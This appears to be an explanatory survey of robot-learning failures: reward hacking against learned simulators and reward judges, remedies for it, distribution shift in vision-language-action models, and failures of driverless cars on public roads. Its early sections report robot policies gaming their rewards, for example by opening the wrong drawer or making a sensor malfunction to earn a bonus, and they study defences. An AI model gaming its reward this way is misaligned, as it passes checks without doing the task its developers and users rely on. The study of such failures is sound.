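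A learned simulator that predicts a robot's movements more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested 18 modified copies of a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. All of them predicted the robot's next movements more accurately than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed in a conventional physics simulator. Singh also trained simulators from scratch, but every policy trained in them fell or stood still. Most of these simulators learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking that contained no falls, so they had no examples of what leads to a fall. The study used no real robot.

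### Which remedies work?

Luo and colleagues propose checking a reward before training. A person or a simulator labels attempts by the starting policy, and the developer checks whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it correctly predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong block, and the share of attempts that ended this way rose from 20% to 69%. The check requires labels for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run, but it only covers types of failure that already occur and that somebody thought to label.

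They also changed the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then renders the images again. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer now appears to have achieved nothing. On the real arm, the resulting policy opened the wrong drawer about as rarely as the one trained on the simulator's record of completion. The method needs a simulator that can move the objects back, but no human labels.

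A camera behind the bin would reveal the hidden cup. Adding a camera would help less when every view is ambiguous, as when a peg stops just short of the bottom of a hole. Combining judges also helped only a little in *FailBench*, where a majority vote among the three best scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone in that test, at about three times the cost. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best judge's score from 0.773 to 0.797.

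*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with a confidence gate, which withholds points when the judge's confidence is low. The judge compares short clips of the robot's attempt with one successful demonstration. The robot earns a point only if a clip clearly matches a later stage of the demonstration than the robot has reached before, so it can't collect points by hovering in one place. In one comparison, a failed cloth-folding attempt earned half as much as a successful one with the gate and 1.89 times as much without it. This suggests that the gate reduces false rewards, but one pair of attempts can't show how reliably. After 30 training attempts, a real robot trained with the gated reward picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, compared with 9 for a reward that only recorded success or failure.

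Schroeder and colleagues improved the judge by training it on many failed and clumsy attempts. Policies trained with this judge succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 of the 40 tasks. When the judge was trained mainly on expert recordings, policies exploited its errors more often. With the full version, most failures instead occurred because the judge's scores stayed too low or too flat for the robot to learn from.

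Penalties on force and energy can discourage violent movements and protect motors. But a simulator calculates these penalties with the same flawed physics, so a gait that exploits an error to gain energy from the floor may also seem efficient. On a real robot, sensors can measure the actual force and current. Neither simulated nor measured penalties would stop the robot from opening the wrong drawer, because that takes about as much force as opening the right one.

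Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to reject a misleading reward before the robot learns from it. When an unexpected reward arrives, the program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using what it has learned so far about which behaviour is valuable, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. If each score $\hat J$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true value $J$, then accepting an experience guarantees

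$$J(\pi_{\text{with}}) \ge \hat J(\pi_{\text{with}}) - \epsilon \ge \hat J(\pi_{\text{without}}) - \epsilon \ge J(\pi_{\text{without}}) - 2\epsilon$$

One accepted experience can therefore do only limited harm, but many small losses could add up. The method prevented hacking in four grid-based games and three simulated control tasks, including one in which a robot could earn a bonus by making a sensor malfunction. The experiments did not include a real robot. The method must start with data that contain no hacking, and the extra training takes a lot of computation.

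Having people test policies on the actual hardware remains the most direct remedy, but small tests can miss rare tricks. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare policies using 20 to 30 real trials. If a policy uses a trick in 5% of attempts, the chance of not seeing it in 20 trials is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. A tester needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and must also recognise it.

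### Why are reports from the field scarce?

Public evidence of reward hacking on real robots comes mainly from laboratories, partly because most robots in service run a fixed policy that developers tested before deployment. If a gait depends on an error in the simulator, the robot will probably fall during its first tests, and the developer will fix the problem without publishing anything. Companies also have little reason to disclose their reward functions or failed training runs.

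Reward hacking that gets past testing may look like an ordinary fault. If a household robot opens the wrong drawer, its owner will probably assume it misunderstood the instruction. An engineer could identify the cause only by checking how the reward model scored similar attempts during training. Few incident records would include that information, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that reward hacking is rare in real robots.

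Testing would protect less against reward hacking if robots kept learning in service, because a hack could develop after release. A fleet would also find behaviour that the judge wrongly approves much faster. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 200 attempts per day, and a particular trick occurs by chance once in 100,000 attempts. A training run of 5,040 attempts would have about a 5% chance of containing the trick, but the fleet would produce it about twice a day. If the judge approved it and the robots shared what they learned, the trick could spread to the whole fleet with the next update.

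A developer could reduce this risk by collecting experience continuously but updating the policy only after people have labelled a sample of its new attempts. Each robot would have to keep its video with the reward it received, so that an engineer could find out which approvals had reinforced the mistake.

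## What happens when a robot meets conditions absent from its training data?

A robot's training data cover only part of what it meets in use, so it can fail even without an attacker or a flawed reward. Researchers call a difference between the conditions in training and in use a distribution shift. Some shifts cause out-of-distribution (OOD) errors, but many do no harm. For example, a robot arm trained on red cups may handle blue ones just as well.

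### Changes in appearance, starting position, task and physics

Suppose a robot arm learned to put a cup into a bin from demonstrations on a single workbench. If somebody then moves the camera, changes the lamp or spreads a tablecloth, the images look different, but the correct movements stay the same.

If the arm instead starts with its elbow raised, it needs a path to the cup that no demonstration contains. A new task, such as taking the cup out of the bin, may use only familiar objects and movements but in an unfamiliar order.

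A change in physics can be invisible. Two gripper fingers that each press with a force $F$ can hold a mass $m$ if

$$2\mu F \ge m g$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu$ at 0.5, an empty 0.2 kg cup needs about 2 newtons, and the same cup filled to 0.5 kg needs 4.9. A policy that learned to squeeze with 3 newtons will drop the full cup. If the cup has a lid, the camera shows no difference before the lift. Domain randomisation varies such quantities in simulation, but a policy that imitates people has seen only the weights those people happened to lift.

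In practice the changes come together. A new kitchen has different light, a higher worktop and heavier cups.

### Why a network always gives an output

A classifier that knows only cups and bottles calculates a score $z$ for each and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{cup}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{cup}}}}{e^{z_{\text{cup}}} + e^{z_{\text{bottle}}}}$$

If a shoe scores 4 as a cup and 1 as a bottle, the classifier reports a cup with 95% probability. That probability depends only on the two scores, not on how closely the image resembles the training data. Training never penalised confidence about shoes because the data contained no shoes.

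Confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. Many networks are linear within each region of their input space, so their scores keep growing as an input moves further from the training data. If the gap between two classes' scores doubles from 3 to 6, the probability of the higher-scoring class rises to 99.8%. In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes confidence towards 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so no real image goes that far, but the proof shows that high confidence is not evidence of a familiar input.

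A robot's policy turns every image it receives into movement commands, and the motors carry them out. This happens even when the image is unlike anything in its training data, unless developers have added a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

### How one error leads to the next

A robot's own small error can also put it in unfamiliar conditions, even on the original workbench. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the policy errs with probability $e$ at each step where the situation resembles the demonstrations. If the policy recovers immediately after each error, it makes $eT$ errors on average.

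In the worst case, the first error takes the robot somewhere no demonstrator went, and every later step is wrong too. The chance that the first error has happened by step $t$ is $1-(1-e)^t$, which is at most $et$. The expected cost is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-e)^t\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,t \;=\; \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is of order $eT^2$. With $e$ = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, $eT$ is 0.1 and $eT^2$ is 10. The exact sum is about 4.9, since an error halfway through ruins only the second half. In both cases, the robot has a 9.5% chance of making at least one error. The costs differ because an error spoils one step in the first case and about 51 steps on average in the second.

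Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the quadratic bound in 2010. A year later, they and Geoffrey Gordon introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot runs its current policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. The data then include the situations that follow the policy's own errors, which lowers the bound to order $eT$ if the expert could recover from such errors easily. The labels don't help when an error can't be undone, such as breaking a glass. DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time and puts an unfinished policy in control of the robot.

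More recent work shows that the quadratic bound can be too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses plain imitation with a loss that penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, it proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D$ measures how much the policy's complete runs differ from the expert's, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length $T$ does not appear. A rough explanation is that a longer demonstration contains more examples, so if the same parameters are used at every step, $e$ can shrink in proportion to $1/T$. Substituting $e = c/T$ into $eT^2$ gives $cT$, which grows only linearly with $T$.

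But a robot arm moves by continuous amounts, so its policy differs slightly from the expert at almost every step. In 2025, Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such errors can grow exponentially with $T$, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. Their result applies to policies that give one smoothly varying action for each situation. Predicting actions in chunks or recording more varied demonstrations can avoid the problem.

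### Recovery on a low-cost arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) measured how often policies recover from their errors on the SO-101, a cheap robot arm with play in its joints and imprecise motors. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, trained four policies on them, and gave each policy 20 trials per task. The policies were ACT and three VLAs, including π0.5, a successor to π0.

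| Policy | Moved one pen | Packed all the snacks | Average over four tasks | Errors it recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 75% | 10% | 33.8% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 10% | 32.5% | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 95% | 30% | 51.3% | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 95% | 55% | 56.3% | 8 of 26 |

The two policies that recovered more often also did better at packing, which takes many movements in a row. That fits the theory, but a comparison of four policies that differ in many other ways can't prove it. All four did badly at sorting blocks by colour, with success rates of 0% to 10%.

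The robot and tasks matched those in the training data, so these failures occurred without a new room or object. Their causes are less clear, because Yu and Qiu say they assigned each failure one main cause, but their percentages for unstable grasps, repeated movements and other causes add up to far more than 100%.

### Moving the camera or the arm

Simulation lets researchers change one condition and keep everything else fixed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test models trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, which are simulated tabletop tasks. It varied the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout.

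In the researchers' first analysis, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but in only 15.8% when the camera view changed and 6.6% when the robot's starting position changed. Only some of these changes were modest, although the researchers describe them all that way. The camera moved up to twice as far away, or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. From 75 degrees to one side, a person might not be able to see the cup either. The joints started 0.1 to 0.5 away from their usual angles, which is 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians.

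The table shows how much the results have changed with two newer models. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes one designed to control a robot at a high rate. The success rates are for the finished benchmark of 10,030 task variants, and the models were again not trained on the changed conditions.

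| Model | Camera | Starting position | Lighting | Background | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 85.2% |
| ZimaBlue | 58.1% | 88.9% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 86.7% |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 55.6% | 69.2% |

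The overall figures for π0.5 and ZimaBlue are simple averages of the seven categories, while the others count every variant equally, so small differences between the two kinds of figure mean little. The improvement since OpenVLA is far too large to come from the difference in averaging.

Weak spots differ between models, so a developer can't assume that a change that hardly affected one model will be harmless for another. Most models handle new lighting well and a new camera position badly, but Leap-VLA does the opposite. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for new starting positions and only 60.9% for new camera positions.

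Even strong models fail noticeably more often on changed tasks. The success rate of the model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) falls from 99.0% on the original tasks to 82.5% on the changed ones, and that of the model in *RoboSeed* (2026) falls from 96.75% to 80.03%. The first model's failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 6.

A camera on the robot's wrist helps when the outside camera moves, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper and keeps a similar close-up view. In the first analysis by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks when the outside view changed, compared with 16.8% for a version without a wrist camera. When they replaced the outside image with a black one, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks.

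Adding objects to the table reduced several models' performance only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models had partly memorised the target's usual position.

Training on altered scenes fixes some weaknesses but not others. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes. Its success rate with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with new starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After similar training, ZimaBlue's score for new camera views rose from 58.1% to 95.4%, while its score for new starting positions fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. Because both models had trained on changed camera views, their higher scores don't show how they would handle a kind of change absent from their training.

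Changes also do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. If a new camera view and dim light each preserved 60% of a model's successes, and their effects were independent, together they would preserve 36%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that it generally performed worse than this calculation predicts. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines more changes at each of five levels, from slightly shifted objects to rearranged scenes, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. The models tested did markedly worse as the changes accumulated.

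### Does the robot follow the instruction?

Rewording the instructions hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, and tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that the model often didn't use them. On one set of tasks, its success rate stayed about the same when they deleted the instruction. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects on the table. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task.

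This happens because of the training data. If one arrangement of objects nearly always goes with one task, the policy can predict the correct movements from the image alone, and training does little to make it depend on the words. *LangForce* (2026) examined scenes that allow several tasks and found that a model with standard training, given only the image, was overconfident about which object the instruction would name.

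Fei and colleagues exaggerate when they say that almost all the models ignore instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still succeeded in 26% of tasks and π0.5 in 47%, which shows how much they can infer from the scene. But π0 normally succeeds in about 94%, so the instructions clearly make a difference. π0 succeeded in only 2% of the tasks where one scene allows several goals.

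Developers can weaken this shortcut by recording several tasks in each scene. The training data for LIBERO-X average six tasks per scene, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on a real robot with instructions that contradicted its training data, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish container. It did much better than its predecessors, but to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what the recordings showed, it needed generated pictures of each intermediate goal as well as the instruction.

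### New combinations of familiar skills

Robots seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar tasks than with unfamiliar surroundings. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that recombines familiar elements. The best model, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations.

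In unfamiliar conditions, a robot may choose the right object but fail to grasp it. *From Intention to Execution* tested vision-language-action models on 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, images and objects. The models often moved towards a sensible goal but failed to carry out the movement precisely. Web images can teach a model what a teapot is, but they don't record the forces and joint angles needed to lift one. The study also found that training a vision-language model on robot movements can erode its general reasoning.

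*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) found similar errors on a real two-armed robot. It compared ACT with three VLAs on household tasks, first in familiar arrangements, then with objects in new places, and finally with new objects as well. ACT was the most stable under familiar conditions, and π0 adapted best to unfamiliar ones. Common failures included grasps that narrowly missed and grippers that opened too soon.

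### What more data and larger models have improved

The strongest evidence that training can overcome these problems comes from tests on real robots in 2026. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), people recorded movements with hand-held grippers in homes, shops, offices and factories. The developers then tested robots on four familiar tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects absent from the training data.

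Without these recordings, the model succeeded in 26% of attempts. That rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of them and 75% with 20,000 hours. The last doubling of the data still added 6 percentage points. Success also rose with model size, from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. There was no matching test in familiar rooms, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from the new surroundings.

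New tasks were still much harder. In a simulated kitchen benchmark, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 57.1% success on multi-step tasks from the training data and 32.1% on unseen ones. The best earlier result on the unseen tasks was 14.9%, and π0.5 scored 1.2%.

*ZimaBlue* directly compares a model's performance in ordinary and altered conditions. Four versions of the model were trained, each on more data than the last, and then all on the same recordings from the type of arm used in the test. Each version attempted eight tasks under controlled laboratory conditions and four tasks with glare, flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or extra objects. The model had no demonstrations of these tasks in these scenes.

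| Additional training data | Ordinary conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| 6,000 hours from various robots | 57.9% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of first-person video | 82.9% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of first-person video | 87.9% | 57.5% |

More data helped under both conditions, but a large gap between them remained. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so a fairer comparison uses only the bowl, bread, air-fryer and toaster tasks, which appear in both. On these, the best version succeeded in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%) under ordinary conditions and 23 of 40 (57.5%) under altered ones. That drop is too large to be chance. The gain from the last doubling of video is less certain, because it amounts to 9 more successes in 40 trials.

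Correcting errors faster also helped. The full system combines a large network, which takes 450 milliseconds per prediction, with a small one that reacts to newer images. Adding the small network raised success from 30% to 57.5% under altered conditions (12 to 23 of 40 trials), but only from 80.8% to 87.9% under ordinary conditions. This suggests that part of the drop in success under altered conditions came from errors the robot corrected too late.

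Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data, and in 60% to 80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new. In one test, it used a pair of large, heavy arms to fold shirts, although its training data had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, controlled them remotely and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. This test comes closest to a test of changed physics, because the arms differ in weight and reach from those in the laundry recordings.

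The variety of the training data seems to matter as much as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%. They also admit that nobody can be sure what is new to a model with such a large training set, because the set may contain a similar movement under another name.

The results for all three models show that robots can now handle many familiar tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but still fail much more often when the task is unfamiliar or several conditions change at once. The results can't be used to rank the models, because each developer chose its own robots, tasks and definition of success.

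### How well do simulated scores predict real performance?

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, concludes that scores on standard simulated tasks correlate only weakly with performance on real robots. Several models now exceed 98% on the LIBERO benchmark, so it can barely distinguish between them. Simulators predict real performance better when they are calibrated to a specific robot and its surroundings. The SimplerEnv benchmark, which copied two real set-ups, predicted results on them well but failed to predict the performance of more recent general-purpose models.

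In simulation, ZimaBlue's large network alone succeeded in 98.0% of tasks with altered lighting and 91.5% with altered backgrounds. On the real arm, the same kind of network succeeded in 36 of 40 trials of the four shared tasks under ordinary conditions and 12 of 40 under altered ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated tests used tasks from the training data and changed one condition at a time, while the real tests used new tasks and often changed several conditions together. The real tests are closer to the conditions a robot would face in somebody's kitchen.

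Real-world tests are often too small to measure success rates precisely. Many studies run only 10 to 20 trials per task, and 16.7% of the papers in the survey report confidence intervals or similar estimates of uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 trials under each condition.

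## What have failures on public roads shown?

Laboratory tests can isolate the cause of a failure, but they can't show which failures happen once driverless cars carry passengers. The best public evidence of those failures comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and publishes its findings. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes recall filings that the companies write, which describe the behaviour and the repair but seldom identify whether the faulty part was learned or hand-written.

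### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept driving at 44 mph |
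| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Kept driving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept driving |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Kept driving |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A collision it could no longer avoid | Began to slow and sounded an alert |

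The sensors detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away, but whenever the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. At a normal walking pace of 1.3 metres per second, she covered 3.4 metres, nearly the width of a lane, between the first LiDAR detection and the first "bicycle" label, and the software discarded that movement. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

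Uber had programmed the one-second pause so that false alarms would not cause hard braking. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s². If the car had braked that hard as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 16 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. The car was 52 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped within 28 metres at that rate.

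The changing labels may well have come from a learned classifier, but the discarded history, the pause and the assumption about crosswalks were design choices. The NTSB's account does not establish that people with bicycles were missing from the training data. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

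### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them. A human driver would have known that someone had just disappeared under the car. Because of these perception errors, the car pulled out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor side impact but in this case injured the woman a second time.

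Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. In its filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It attributed the failure to the "collision detection subsystem", which doesn't establish whether a learned component was at fault.

The case also shows that company reports can be unreliable evidence. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report.

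### Waymo's eight recalls

Waymo has by far the longest public record. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth, and two more followed in November.

| Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck that was being towed |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a telephone pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
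| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into a flooded road |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones on freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic |

In the first case, two Waymo cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed backwards, at an angle to the tow vehicle, and Waymo said its software predicted the truck's movement wrongly. This was plausibly an out-of-distribution error because the arrangement was unusual, but Waymo did not say whether its training data contained anything similar. In the telephone pole crash, by contrast, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", so the car treated hitting it as less serious than it was.

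### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new release, broadly deployed in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and the old feature then made it move on.

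So perception worked well enough for the car to yield, but the prediction was wrong, and the decision rule gave that prediction priority over the stop arm. Waymo's repair changed that priority. The filing doesn't state whether the new prediction method was learned.

School buses are also a common sight, though Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the first publicised case an "edge case", according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The software could recognise school buses and had a feature for them. The failure came from how an update interacted with older code, which could have happened without any machine learning.

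Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the reports continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of those could have involved cars that had not yet received the repair. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) describes a later citation, the district's 20th of the school year, on 1 December, after the installation had finished.

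The counts don't fully match Waymo's explanation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the flaw, all after 25 September, but Austin alone had counted 19 incidents by 20 November. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any of these incidents that happened before the September release must have had another cause.

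A later case clearly had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. The software was right to stop and a human overruled it, though a more reliable detector would not have needed a human's answer.

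On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate because, it said, "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a repair can fix one cause and leave others that produce the same behaviour, and later updates may have dealt with those.

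### Detecting a flood and driving into it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could slow for the water without stopping on faster roads. This suggests that the software noticed the water but made the wrong decision. It may also have underestimated the depth, which would be partly a perception error.

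A simple calculation illustrates how a car can recognise a hazard and still drive on. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the water is too deep, $C_{\text{flood}}$ is the cost of driving into deep water, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ is the cost of stopping on a fast road, where another car might run into the back. Stopping is better if

$$p\, C_{\text{flood}} > C_{\text{stop}}$$

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability $p$ that the water is deep exceeds 2%. If its planner treats driving into deep water as only five times as bad, the car will drive on until $p$ reaches 20%. Waymo has not published how its planner decides when to stop, so the wrong balance could have come from training or from a number an engineer set.

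The car had a response to floodwater, so its developers had considered flooding in general. Deep water on a fast road may have been rarer in the training data, but the filing has no information on that, and its cause field is blank.

Waymo's interim fix restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, to avoid flooding on fast roads. But in May, people filmed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Such restrictions work only if the operator can predict where the hazard will be.

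### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

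According to the filing, the cars in the Phoenix cases did not recognise the signs, while in the Bay Area the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the cones is a perception problem, but a car that recognises them and still enters the closed lane to avoid something else has made a bad decision, and training it on more pictures of cones would not help.

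Waymo's update addressed both possible faults. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one case, three cars drove into a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway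 rides everywhere else. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in these closures and is still working on a permanent fix.

Construction zones are common, and Waymo knew about them before it launched the service. Its cars still failed at closures in April, May, October and November. A lack of training data on construction zones therefore doesn't convincingly explain all of these failures, although the particular layout of cones, signs and traffic could have been new each time. To check, outsiders would need the recorded images and the software's internal outputs, which the filings don't include.

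### An officer out of sight and a city without power

The other recall of November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car followed an officer's signal, but then something blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) adds that the car had stopped as instructed, but moved off once the junction looked clear and hit another vehicle. If that account is right, the car detected the officer's signal correctly, but its software did not keep applying the instruction. The sticker tests described earlier found that some production cars keep a stop sign in memory after it goes out of view. An officer's instruction can change at any moment, so the software must also determine when it no longer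 applies.

Waymo cars failed for a different reason during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the gridlock. Waymo said later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they have detected, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind.

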